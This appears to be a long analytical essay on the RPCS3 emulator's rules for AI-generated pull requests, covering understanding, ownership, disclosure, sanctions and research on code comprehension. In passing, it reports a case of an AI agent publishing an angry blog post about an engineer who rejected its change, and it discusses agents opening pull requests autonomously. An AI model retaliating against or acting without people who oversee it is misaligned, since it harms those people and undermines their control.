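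A maintainer can check the first three abilities with a few questions in the pull request. The maintainer has to predict the fourth, but the contributor's response to a small request during review gives some evidence. If the maintainer asks for a smaller buffer in one mode and the contributor rewrites the whole file, the contributor probably doesn't know what the original lines did.

Typing the code doesn't replace any of this, since people can copy an example by hand without understanding it. People can also understand code they didn't type, and one Slashdot commenter wouldn't consider a patch pure AI code if a human could explain every line, even if the LLM's output were unchanged. Testing is also separate from understanding, as the earlier example of the Mac owner and the freezing game showed.

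### What it means to own code

The word "own" could refer to copyright. Most of RPCS3's files carry the GNU General Public License, which relies on somebody holding copyright in the code. In the forum thread *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase*, a maintainer of Godot, an open-source game engine, opposes generated code partly because it may not be copyrightable. The RPCS3 team may share that worry, but its AI rules don't mention copyright, and a person can hold the copyright in a patch without understanding why it works.

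Ownership can also be a feeling. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT regarded an average of 44.6% of their submitted code as their own, compared with 80.8% for students who worked without AI. Maintainers can't check whether a contributor feels ownership of a patch, and a contributor may be very proud of one that breaks the emulator.

Responsibility is the sense that fits the README best. Another open-source project's rules, *AI usage* (2026), describe it more fully. The contributor bears the whole responsibility for a change, must be able to argue for it, and may not defend it by saying that the AI said so. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) also connected ownership with accountability, and felt that people who know their code deeply can fix it faster when something goes wrong.

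That Mac owner might sincerely promise to fix any later trouble but be unable to do so without understanding the code. Even a contributor who fully understands a patch may lose interest in emulation a month after the merge, and the team can't hold a volunteer to a promise. It therefore helps if contributors write down the cause of the fault and the reason for the fix in the pull request, where the next developer can find them.

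### How well people understand code from an LLM

Several recent experiments measured this directly. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java programming tasks. Each participant solved one task by hand and another with an LLM chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in the finished programs, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one, and asked the participants to find them.

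Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they wrote themselves, 80% in code they produced with the LLM, and 66.9% in a ready-made solution they had never seen. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that finding one error took about 33 seconds in self-written code, 42 in LLM-assisted code, and 87 in unseen code.

Using an LLM somewhat reduced people's understanding of the code, but they still knew it far better than a stranger's code. This fits the team's decision not to treat all LLM-written code as slop. The results for unseen code may also explain why the team wants the submitter in particular to understand the patch. A maintainer opening a pull request is reading code for the first time, which was the hardest condition in the experiment. RPCS3's maintainers know the surrounding program much better than the participants knew theirs, but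 a submitter who understands the patch can still catch errors that a reviewer would miss.

The participants did not make up for their weaker understanding by checking more. Oertel and colleagues found no obvious difference in the screen recordings between how people verified the two kinds of code. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one summed up the method as "tests pass, zap, done". The LLM was fairly small and had its reasoning mode switched off, and people may pay even less attention to a stronger model that seldom makes mistakes on such tasks.

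AI agents seem to leave people with less understanding of their code than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets shown in the questions, and added new features without the agent.

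People who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately but scored much lower on the questions. They were worse at recognising parts of their code and at saying what a snippet was for, but not clearly worse at predicting what would happen if a snippet changed. Of these skills, prediction is the closest to foreseeing side effects, so the result supports RPCS3's rule less fully than the lower scores suggest.

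In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who knew little about web programming submitted code with the agent that was as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less. Across the study, the accuracy of the first website barely predicted how well its maker understood it. A maintainer who receives a tidy, working patch therefore can't assume that its submitter could explain it.

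The second PC Gamer article advised vibe coders to comb through the LLM's output before submitting it. The experiment gives this advice some support, since students who accepted the agent's edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 62% for those who accepted edits automatically. But the groups had only seven and six people, and the students who went file by file also knew more to begin with. Even they scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot.

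Those students were building something new, whereas an RPCS3 contributor changes a large program that other people wrote. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) is closer to that situation because its 15 participants worked on an existing program. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, improved their performance but not their understanding of the program. One participant said Copilot made it possible to write code "without having to think or understand" which other parts of the program the code affected. In an emulator, a fix for one game can break another by affecting those other parts.

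Understanding how generated code interacts with the rest of the program is probably harder than reading its individual lines. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 591 pull requests from AI agents and classed over 90% of the constructs in their Python code as basic. RPCS3's C++ is harder to read, but the same distinction applies. For example, a line that makes one thread wait for another is easy to read, but to know whether it is safe, a contributor has to know what the other thread may be waiting for at that moment.

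### Communication from a person

The team counts code as communication, which must "come from" a human. This more plausibly means that a person decided to send the code and answers for it than that a person wrote it, because the sentence contrasts the human contributor with an agent "acting autonomously". The strict, literal reading would exclude code that an LLM wrote. Noorali interpreted the rule more strictly, as a duty to type out all communication oneself.

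The reason for the rule is clearest in code review. When a maintainer asks why a patch clears a cache before each frame, the answer should show whether the contributor knows why. If the contributor pastes the question into an LLM and sends back its reply, the maintainer learns only what the LLM can say about the patch, which the maintainer could have learned by asking an LLM directly. The reply may also be convincing but wrong, which takes up more of the maintainer's time.

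Contributors who relied on AI will often be tempted to do this. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* reports that AI assistance nearly halved people's odds of correctly explaining code. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if four in five people could explain their code unaided, halving the odds would reduce that to about two in three.

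The README's third paragraph complicates the human-communication rule in the first, because the team asks there that pull requests "opened by AI agents or automated tools" include a disclosure. A pull request's code and written description both count as communication, so an agent that opens one seems to break the rule. A complete ban on agents, as in Neowin's headline, would make the third paragraph pointless. But if that paragraph exempts any agent that includes a disclosure, the rule covers very little.

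The word "autonomously" suggests a better reading. A person may direct an agent to write a change, check the result, and have the agent open the pull request, as long as the person then answers the team's questions. In that case, the agent is working as a tool. This reading fits the team's promise not to ban people who disclose, and its demand to know what "human testing or review" took place before submission. The mention of automated tools probably also covers ordinary bots, such as those that propose updates to a program's libraries.

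The team doesn't define "autonomously", so some cases will remain unclear. For example, someone might tell an agent to work through RPCS3's open bug reports overnight and submit any fixes it produces. The team would have good grounds to call that agent autonomous because, although a person gave the order, nobody chose or checked the individual patches.

### Five cases

Using an LLM to rename a variable across 40 files is the kind of repetitive refactoring the team described, and the contributor can easily understand the change despite its size. The remaining risk is that the rename breaks code the contributor's own computer never compiles, such as Mac-only code, or a setting that the program looks up by its old name. The automated builds should catch most of the compilation errors, and a search for the old name should find the setting. If the contributor has done that search and is open about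 using an LLM, the team should have no objection.

The team explicitly permits contributors to have an LLM explain disassembled code from the console's system software and then write a fix by hand. A contributor who does this may still fail the test of understanding. If the LLM's explanation is wrong, for example about a function returning zero when it fails, the contributor may write a fix for a fault that doesn't exist. The explanation is only a hypothesis until somebody compares it with what a game or a real PlayStation 3 does.

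Another contributor generates a patch with an LLM, tests it on three games and can explain every line. A strict reading of the permitted purposes would require the team to refuse the patch, but the team's replies suggest that they would review it if the contributor disclosed the LLM's part. The maintainer should still ask about side effects, because three games are a tiny part of a library of more than 3,500 titles, and a contributor can explain every line without knowing what else depends on it. A contributor who chose the three games because they use the changed function in different ways shows much more understanding than one who tested three games they happened to own.

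A non-native speaker who writes a comment in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it would break the rule as Noorali interpreted it. But the README's wording can be read as allowing the translation, because the thoughts are the contributor's own and no agent is acting autonomously. Translation also serves the rule's purpose, since the maintainer still finds out what the contributor knows. However, the LLM might strengthen the argument while translating, for instance by turning "I think this fixes it" into a confident claim about the cause. Contributors can guard against this by asking for a plain translation and posting the original underneath. This case for allowing translation doesn't extend to answers the LLM composes itself, even if the contributor asks for them in Portuguese.

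An agent might also find RPCS3 on its own, write a patch and open a pull request with an honest disclosure. The disclosure would have to state that no human had tested or reviewed the code. This would satisfy the third paragraph but show that the submission fails the first, because no person owns the code, understands it or is there to discuss it. The team could close the pull request without breaking its promise not to ban people for disclosed code, since that promise doesn't require the team to accept the code.

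The case is plausible, since the second PC Gamer article mentions a software engineer who rejected an AI agent's change and later discovered that the agent had published an angry blog post about him. If the owner of such an agent studied the patch, tested it and took over the discussion, the RPCS3 team could treat it much like any other patch a person had generated.

### Whether competent programmers need AI

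The team told its critics on X that programmers who fully understand a fix "can write the same code without AI". The reply isn't part of the rules, but its argument has two premises: contributors must understand what they submit, and anyone who understands a piece of code that well could have written it. It follows that anyone who needs an LLM to write their code doesn't meet the team's standard.

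The second premise is doubtful, because following a solution is easier than finding it. An LLM might suggest that a crash happens because one thread frees memory while another is still reading it. A competent programmer could confirm this in a debugger, understand it completely, and rewrite the fix from scratch the next day. Without the suggestion, the same programmer might have searched for weeks. This person "can write the same code" after the LLM has helped, but might not have been able to before.

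Even where the premise holds, people can have good reasons to use a tool they don't need. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to finish a task by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the LLM. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do. The most common theme was doing familiar work faster (45%), followed by taking on work they couldn't do before (36.9%). Many in the first group could presumably have done the work without AI, but still valued the time it saved.

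AI might also help people learn to write the code themselves. The evidence is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on how they use it. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had let it write the code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), citing research from Anthropic, reports that learners who delegated their code to AI had 17% lower comprehension scores, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65%. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a junior developer described AI as a personal tutor, though most interviewees thought learning with it tends to be shallower.

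These results support the distinction in the README more than the argument on X. Asking an LLM how something works is research, which the team permits, and it appears to be the better way to learn. A newcomer might need to question an LLM about the emulator's graphics code for a month before writing a sound patch by hand, and would still meet the team's standard.

The team conceded part of the objection when it added that capable programmers tend to use LLMs for repetitive refactoring. They could do that by hand, so the team accepts that saving time is a good enough reason to use AI. That reason seems to apply beyond refactoring, since adding the same safety check to 50 system functions and writing the tests for them are just as tedious. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 42 of 57 practitioners said AI assistants had transformed their development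 process. The benefits they described included less repetitive work and also easier experiments with new languages.

The argument is stronger as a rule of thumb about who sends generated patches. *AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers* examined open-source projects after Copilot arrived and found that productivity rose mainly among less experienced contributors at the edges of a project, and that code written after AI was adopted needed more rework. A maintainer who receives a large generated patch from a stranger therefore has some reason to suspect that the submitter doesn't understand it.

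The team's experience probably makes that suspicion stronger than it should be. The team said that the slop pull requests it had seen did not come from capable programmers, but reviewers notice an LLM's work most easily when it is bad. If a skilled contributor had used an LLM, checked everything and submitted a clean patch without mentioning it, the team would most likely have counted the patch as evidence of what people can do without AI.

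PlayStation 5 emulation shows what happens when few people apply a standard like RPCS3's. Fenlon counts nearly 600 forks, or separate copies, of KytyPS5, a young emulator, and describes many people using AI to gain a few frames per second in a single game. One participant joked about being "a developer with AI" and added that everyone was. Another complained that such large sets of changes are hard to merge while keeping to the emulator's intended design. A patch that helps one game may be useful in a private copy even if nobody understands it, but somebody has to understand it before it can safely go into the shared emulator.

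## Disclosing the use of AI

In its README, the RPCS3 team asks contributors to state in the pull request description which parts of the change are AI-generated and what testing or review a person did before submitting it. The team doesn't ask for the name of the AI tool, the model version or the prompts. It may close a pull request without review if the disclosure is missing.

Suppose a contributor has fixed crackling sound with the help of an AI agent. This invented disclosure would meet the rule:

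> An AI agent wrote the new buffering code and its unit test. I wrote the change to the settings menu. I read all the generated code, built the emulator on an M2 MacBook Air, and played *Ridge Racer 7* and *Demon's Souls* for about an hour each. The crackling stopped in both. I have not run it on Windows or Linux.

This one would not:

> I made this with some help from AI. The code is clean and production-ready, and all checks pass.

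A maintainer learns from the first disclosure which code to read most closely, which games to skip at first, and that somebody still has to try the change on a PC. In the second, "some help from AI" could mean anything from one renamed variable to the entire patch. The claim that all checks pass adds nothing, because the automated checks run on every pull request and the maintainer can see the results. The contributor also praises the code but doesn't mention any testing by a person.

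The team sets no minimum amount of testing. A contributor who writes "I don't own a Mac, so nobody has run this on one" has answered the question about testing, and the maintainers can look for a tester. Admitting to no testing at all also answers it, but the team complains about that kind of submission.

A disclosure can also go out of date. The README refers to testing "prior to submission", but pull requests often change during review. If a maintainer asks for a correction and the contributor has an LLM rewrite the function, the original disclosure no longer matches the code. The team doesn't ask contributors to update the disclosure, though the maintainer would need the update for the same reasons as the original.

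### Who has to disclose

The README requirement applies to pull requests "opened by AI agents or automated tools". The threat on X, as quoted by PC Gamer, targeted people who submit AI slop "without disclosing" and did not distinguish by who or what opens the pull request.

A contributor might copy a function from a chat with an LLM, paste it into the emulator's code and open the pull request by hand. The README, read literally, doesn't require them to disclose anything, but according to the post on X, the team might ban them if the function turns out to be slop. If the function is sound, neither text clearly requires them to mention the LLM.

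That last exemption is of little use, because contributors often can't tell whether it applies to them. Someone who doesn't know that a patch breaks a game on another processor will believe the code is sound and stay silent.

The press has interpreted the disclosure rule in two ways. TweakTown wrote that the guidelines require disclosure of AI-generated code in general, while Techopedia described a requirement for automated or agent-submitted pull requests.

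The narrow reading has some support. The README section came after the first post, so the team may have deliberately limited the duty to disclose to cases where it can't assume that a person has looked at the code. A question about "human testing or review" makes most sense for a submission from a machine. The section's first paragraph already requires a person who pastes in ten lines to understand them.

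But under the narrow reading, the duty to disclose depends on who opens the pull request. An agent can write an entire patch and then open the pull request itself or leave that to its user. The code and the user's understanding of it are the same in both cases, and if the agent works through the user's GitHub account, the maintainer may not see a difference. The team also presented the section on X as guidelines for AI-generated code, without limiting them to agents. It most likely wants people to disclose any substantial generated code, and could make this clear by writing "pull requests containing AI-generated code" instead. Until it does, a person who pastes in code from an LLM would be wise to disclose it.

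### Borderline uses of AI

Even with that wording, contributors would have to decide what counts as generated. Other projects have faced the same question, and *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) quotes many of their answers.

Editor autocompletion ranges from finishing a variable's name to proposing a whole function. Editors could finish names long before LLMs existed, and disclosing this doesn't help a maintainer. A proposed function is generated code, even if the contributor only pressed Tab to accept it. Kornia's developers, who maintain a computer-vision library, put autocompletion in a middle category called "AI-assisted", between human-written and AI-generated work. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy and promise not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong category.

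Godot's developers presume that code under 15 lines is trivial rather than substantial unless someone shows otherwise. That would be risky for RPCS3, where a one-line change to the order of memory operations could freeze games only on ARM Macs. Godot's other criteria would suit the emulator better. They include the complexity of the code, the contributor's experience with the project and the risk of merging the change.

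AI-written tests are part of the patch, so a contributor should disclose them even if a person wrote all the code they check. The rule for Nextcloud, a file-sharing server, explicitly mentions tests. Disclosure matters because an LLM may derive a test from the code the test is supposed to check. If a function wrongly returns 16 and the LLM writes a test that expects 16, the test passes and the mistake looks like intended behaviour. Passing such a test also doesn't count as the human testing that RPCS3's team asks about.

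Suppose a contributor writes a patch by hand and asks an LLM only to look for mistakes. If it finds none, the patch contains no generated text and the README requires no disclosure on any reading. It would be different for Keras, a machine-learning library whose developers want to know about the use of an AI coding agent "in any capacity". If the LLM instead suggests a replacement for three lines and the contributor accepts it, those lines are generated. Either way, the contributor shouldn't present the LLM's check as human review.

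RPCS3's team permits research with AI, which may leave no generated text in the patch, but doesn't mention disclosing it. The developers of shap, a library for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, use a tracking scheme that covers this case. Its lowest level, "Advised", is for guidance from the AI model Claude that a person then implemented.

An RPCS3 contributor would still do well to mention such research when a fix depends on an LLM's unchecked claim. The source of an idea matters less if the contributor has verified it independently.

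### What reviewers gain from a disclosure

Robles and German (2026) argue in *You can contribute if you* that contributing used to take so much time and effort that many attempts never reached a project. A submission was therefore evidence that somebody had put in effort, and even a weak one could come from a newcomer worth teaching. AI weakens that evidence, and a disclosure gives maintainers some of the missing information directly.

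The most immediate use of disclosure is to guide the review. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the rules of 67 open-source projects and concluded that disclosure saves maintainers from guessing how a contribution was made. They quote the developers of Spec Kit, a GitHub project, who say that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". If 40 lines of a 300-line patch to RPCS3 were generated, disclosure would help in this way only if the contributor identified those 40 lines, because a general mention of AI would make the maintainer suspicious of all 300.

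It is less certain that reviewers use the information well. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with different results. In one, Tang and colleagues had 28 students inspect and repair code from an LLM. The students performed better and did more of some kinds of checking when they knew where the code came from. In the other, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed changes labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex.

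The first experiment supports disclosure more directly, but it is small. The second tested only a label without further details. RPCS3's team asks where the generated code is and what testing was done, which gives a reviewer more useful information than a label alone.

The account of testing is especially useful for the macOS build, which has one main tester. If a contributor reports playing two games on an M2 Mac, that tester can start with other games or another model of Mac, though they may still want to repeat the contributor's tests.

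A disclosure also makes someone answerable for the code. A maintainer can question a contributor who writes "I read all the generated code", and the statement normally stays on GitHub after the merge. If the sound starts to lag six months later, another developer can look up which parts the contributor wrote, which parts the agent wrote, and who said they had checked the code.

Reviewers seem to care about this. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 29.3% selected unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored pull request, compared with 14.6% for human-authored ones. Hora and colleagues also mention a legal use. An LLM sometimes reproduces part of its training data almost word for word, and a record of generated code would help a project find what to examine if somebody later complained.

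### Whether disclosure invites prejudice

A contributor might reasonably worry that the RPCS3 team will think less of a sound patch once it knows that an LLM wrote part of it. The team's posts about slop and "AI bros" do little to ease that worry, and its promise not to ban people who disclose doesn't guarantee that it will judge their code on its merits.

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human-authored ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. These habits are self-reported, and the questions concerned work that an AI system had substantially produced. The extra caution may reflect experience rather than prejudice if such code has caused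 more trouble in the past.

An experiment can separate the two by showing reviewers the same code with different labels. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft software engineers each review four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the description mentioned AI use and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

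Mentioning AI had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. On a standardised scale of the author's competence, the estimated difference was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Naming a senior author instead of a junior one raised the rating by 0.18. For newcomers to RPCS3, whose short record is visible on GitHub, inexperience may be a greater handicap than disclosing AI use.

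The result may not carry over to RPCS3, though. Nearly 98% of the engineers used AI to write code, and the researchers did not check how many had noticed the disclosure. Butler and colleagues also describe a study by Gai and colleagues, in which reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The difference came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Nobody has published how many of RPCS3's maintainers use AI, so it is hard to say which group they resemble.

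This reassuring result is in tension with the argument that disclosure guides reviewers, because the engineers at Microsoft did not leave more comments on code when the description mentioned AI. If reviewers ignore a label, it can't harm honest contributors, but reviewers also can't use it to decide where to look. Disclosure works best if reviewers examine the generated parts more closely and then judge them by the usual standard.

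In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) examined 14,300 GitHub commits found by searching for the names of AI tools and related terms. Commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than the others, but the tone of the responses stayed neutral. The credit may not have caused the difference, because developers may be more likely to credit AI for larger or stranger changes.

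*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), based on the same survey of 239 practitioners, also found that respondents did not treat AI authorship as a reason for automatic rejection. They wanted a change of limited size, a rationale that fits the project, testing beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after merging. A good disclosure to RPCS3 would cover the testing, and a contributor could easily add the rationale to the same description.

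### Who bears the burden

Contributors who disclose their use of AI have to write a few more sentences and may then have to answer more questions. Those who don't disclose it avoid both unless somebody catches them, so the rule makes more work for careful people than for the people it was written for.

The available figures suggest that many people don't disclose their use of AI. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, looked at eight established scientific Python projects, all of which ask about AI in their pull request forms. In the median project, contributors disclosed AI use in 4.56% of pull requests from January to September 2026. Among 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask about AI, the median was 0.43%.

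Nobody knows how many of those pull requests involved AI, so these rates are lower bounds on its use. But 715 of 917 respondents to Li and colleagues' community survey said they use AI for quantum tasks, and it would be surprising if so little of that work reached the projects' code. The people whose disclosure RPCS3's team most wants seem to usually stay silent. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that contributors disclosed AI use in only 13.9% of the pull requests it examined.

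Some coding agents partly automate disclosure by adding a line to the commit message that credits them. This probably helps explain why Kraishan found explicit credit in 80.5% of commits that mentioned Claude but only 9% of those that mentioned Copilot. However, RPCS3's team asks contributors to describe their testing, which the line leaves out, and doesn't ask them to name the tool.

The remaining burden is small for a careful contributor. Someone who has read the generated code and played two games needs perhaps two minutes to write that down, and a good pull request would describe the testing anyway. The rule is much harder to meet honestly for someone who has done no testing, which is a point in its favour, because that person must either test the patch, admit that they haven't, or lie.

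The team can't verify most of what contributors write in response. A maintainer can't watch somebody read code, and a person willing to submit untested work may also be willing to invent a test. But specific false statements are easier to expose. If a contributor claims to have played *Ridge Racer 7* for an hour on an M2 Mac, and the game crashes at the title screen on a tester's identical machine, the contributor will need to explain the discrepancy. The team couldn't make that comparison if the contributor had written only "carefully tested".

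A project can also ask for evidence. Yang and colleagues report that Kornia's developers require contributors to paste part of their local test log into any pull request that changes how the program works. RPCS3's team could ask for the emulator's log or a short recording of the game. Contributors could fake these too, but that would take more effort than writing a false sentence, and honest contributors will often have them already.

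### Whether it matters how somebody wrote the code

Some developers reject disclosure because they think the origin of code is irrelevant. In *AI disclosure*, a mailing-list thread at the IETF, which sets many internet standards, a developer of the networking software FRR said that project had decided against disclosure. The developer explained that the project reviews every pull request and each is either acceptable or not, so the use of AI should not affect the decision. Someone replied that this was rational for code but not for documents that might end up in contracts or intellectual property disputes.

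The argument is strongest where review is thorough. If maintainers could reliably find every fault, they wouldn't need to know who or what wrote the code. RPCS3's maintainers can't, so they have to decide where to focus their limited time. Knowing a patch's origin can help them decide, even though it doesn't show whether the patch is good.

Disclosure alone is weak evidence of quality, however, since a patch honestly disclosed as AI-written may be terrible or excellent. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) distinguishes making AI use visible from making a contribution reviewable, which also depends on the evidence a project requires.

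By that standard, the question about testing is the better part of RPCS3's rule. It would be just as useful for code written by hand, and asking everyone would avoid both the problem of scope and any stigma attached to AI. The team does have a reason to ask about AI-generated code in particular. Someone who spends a weekend fixing a game by hand will almost certainly run it to check the fix, while an agent's user can submit a patch without opening the emulator. But the team would cover that case too if it asked every contributor which games they had tested, and on what hardware. It could ask separately which parts came from an AI system.

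### RPCS3's rule among 281 policies

To find out what other projects require, Hora and colleagues started with the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. They considered only repositories with at least 100 commits, including one in 2026, and excluded copies of other projects.

They then searched three kinds of file. They found dedicated policy files, with names such as AI_POLICY.md, in 33 repositories. Guidelines for contributors existed in 1,428 repositories, 317 of which used terms such as "LLM" or "AI agents" in them. The researchers read those 317 and found AI policies in 228. Of the 775 repositories with instruction files for coding agents, 34 had policies in those files. Some repositories appeared in more than one search, so the total was 245. The researchers added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations,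 including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, to reach 281.

Each of the three authors classified a third of the policies by hand. They recorded what each policy allowed for code, for communication, and for issues and security reports, as well as its position on disclosure, accountability and human involvement. As a check, two authors independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgments, or 90%.

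The researchers found that 137 policies, or 48.8%, require contributors to disclose AI use. Another 131 don't mention whether disclosure is required, and 13 explicitly make it optional. These figures cover only projects with a policy, and the researchers found no policy in most of the popular repositories. Even if all 137 requirements came from the original 2,000 repositories, they would apply to fewer than 7% of them.

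Policies that specify where to disclose AI use usually name the pull request description, which accounts for 68 of the 105 places the researchers counted. Commit messages account for 28, and the rest are issue descriptions and comments. The policy of FreeCAD, a design program, names both the pull request description and the commit messages. Some policies require disclosure without specifying where.

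Projects agree less on what contributors should write. Of 122 requirements about content, 46% cover how the contributor used AI, 32.8% the name of the agent, 13% the extent of its use and 7.4% the model version. Naming the tool is controversial. The Linux kernel's developers stopped requiring model names in commit messages to avoid giving proprietary software companies free advertising. The developers of Requests, a Python library, tell contributors to remove lines that credit an LLM as co-author.

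RPCS3's rule would not have appeared in this study because the researchers did not search READMEs. The project asks for disclosure in the pull request description, which is the usual place. It asks which parts are AI-generated, much as other projects commonly ask how AI was used or how much. It does not ask for the tool's name, which avoids the argument about advertising. The question about human testing is more unusual. Many projects require people to test their work, but none of the study's categories for the content of a disclosure includes describing that testing.

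The researchers also followed 92 dedicated policy files, drawn from the 10,000 most popular repositories, to see how often they change. Projects created 84 of these files in 2026 and revised 51% of all 92 at least once. The median length of the revised policies grew from 45 lines to 50. Only 31 of the 196 commits came with a clear reason, and seven of those were meant to improve the disclosure rules. Clarifying who has to disclose AI use to RPCS3 would therefore be an ordinary kind of revision.

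*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same authors, found 118 policies in the 1,000 most popular repositories. This allows a rough comparison over time.

| | Hora and Robbes | Hora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories searched | 1,000 | 2,000, plus 36 chosen projects and organisations |
| Policies found | 118 | 281 |
| Permit or welcome AI-assisted code | 78% | 83.3% |
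| Require disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3% (a high level) |

The small drop in the share that require disclosure probably doesn't reflect a real change. The later study included less popular repositories, another kind of file and a hand-picked group of projects, and its first category covered only code, while the earlier study's covered contributions in general. The earlier study also counted requirements generously. One of its examples of required disclosure comes from Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, whose developers only "encourage" it. Both studies show that about half of the policies require disclosure and that most of the others leave the matter open.

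Both studies describe projects' written policies, but neither measures what happens after projects adopt them. Hora and Robbes note that it is unclear whether contributors disclose their use of AI, and Hora and colleagues leave it to future research whether people follow the policies and whether measures against slop reduce it. They cite Chen and colleagues' analysis of 385 policies, which found that projects with a policy had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. That is encouraging for RPCS3, but projects may adopt a policy because they already receive more AI-assisted code, which would lead to more disclosures even if the policy didn't change anyone's behaviour.

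## Detecting undisclosed AI code, closing pull requests and banning contributors

RPCS3's team can close a pull request or ban the contributor for hiding AI use. The README and the posts on X give different grounds for these sanctions, so contributors can't be sure what they risk.

### Closures, bans and the threat on X

According to RPCS3's README, maintainers may, but don't have to, close a pull request "without review" if an AI agent or automated tool opened it and the description lacks a disclosure. Closure is a mild penalty, since the contributor can usually add the disclosure and try again, although the README doesn't mention resubmission.

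A repository ban stops a person from contributing to RPCS3, at least from the same account. The README warns of a ban for "repeated violations" but doesn't define a violation or specify how many lead to a ban. The warning comes between the complaint about untested slop and the paragraph on disclosure, so it most naturally refers to submitting slop. On that reading, a contributor who repeatedly submits untested code could be banned even if they disclose their AI use, but repeatedly hiding AI use in sound code would risk only closed pull requests. "Violations" could also cover every rule in the section.

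The team's threats on X went further. In its first post, the team warned of bans for people who submit slop without disclosing it, and didn't mention repeat offenses. In a later reply, quoted by HotHardware, it said it would ban people "that do not disclose AI usage while submitting code to us". Taken literally, this means a contributor could be banned for a single undisclosed use of AI, even in a perfect patch.

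The team promises not to ban people who disclose AI use, except for abuse, but that exception is also vague. PC Gamer quotes the team's example of abuse as "throwing a lot of random slop at us". A contributor who has openly submitted two poor patches could reasonably argue that two isn't "a lot", though the argument would be weak after a dozen.

The README section came after these threats and is the text contributors are most likely to read. Its rule that contributors are banned only after repeated violations has therefore probably replaced the threat of an immediate ban, but the team has never said so.

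News outlets don't appear to have reported any bans or closures under the rules since May, and the team hasn't published any figures. Closed pull requests normally stay visible on GitHub, so an outsider could look for them, but bans are much harder to trace. There is too little public evidence to tell how often the team uses either sanction, or whether the threat of them has changed what people submit.

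### Telling AI code from human code

The team can only punish undisclosed AI use that it detects. The reply that Kotaku reported, that nobody could have handwritten such slop, is reasonable for the most blatant submissions. An LLM may write 300 tidy lines of code that depend on a function the emulator has never had. A person who had spent days writing those lines would almost certainly have tried to compile them and noticed the error. Some submissions also still contain a message from the LLM to its user.

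The reply doesn't work for competent AI code. Person (2026), in *All My Hobbies Are Getting Slopped Up, And It’s Exhausting*, complains that AI has made it hard to tell which hobbyist developers know what they are doing. Person mentions *Ship of Harkinian*, a PC version of a *Legend of Zelda* game, and links to a Kotaku story about its team admitting to years of AI use. Fans' anger at the admission suggests that many hadn't noticed the AI use.

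Maintainers may also mistake clumsy human code for LLM output. A beginner may comment on every obvious line, copy a function without seeing why it doesn't fit, or add a check for an error that can't occur, all habits that maintainers associate with LLMs. Even an explicit credit to an AI tool may mislead them. One GamingOnLinux reader complained that GitHub sometimes names Copilot as co-author of pull requests written without an LLM.

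As LLMs improve, a maintainer's suspicions can become much less reliable even if the maintainer wrongly suspects handwritten code no more often than before. Suppose, for illustration, that strangers send RPCS3 100 pull requests, of which 30 contain undisclosed AI code and 70 are handwritten. If a maintainer suspects 80% of the AI group and 10% of the handwritten group, 24 suspicions are correct and 7 are false, so nearly a quarter fall on innocent contributors. If LLMs improve until the maintainer suspects only 30% of the AI group, 9 suspicions are correct and 7 are still false, so the innocent share rises to 44%.

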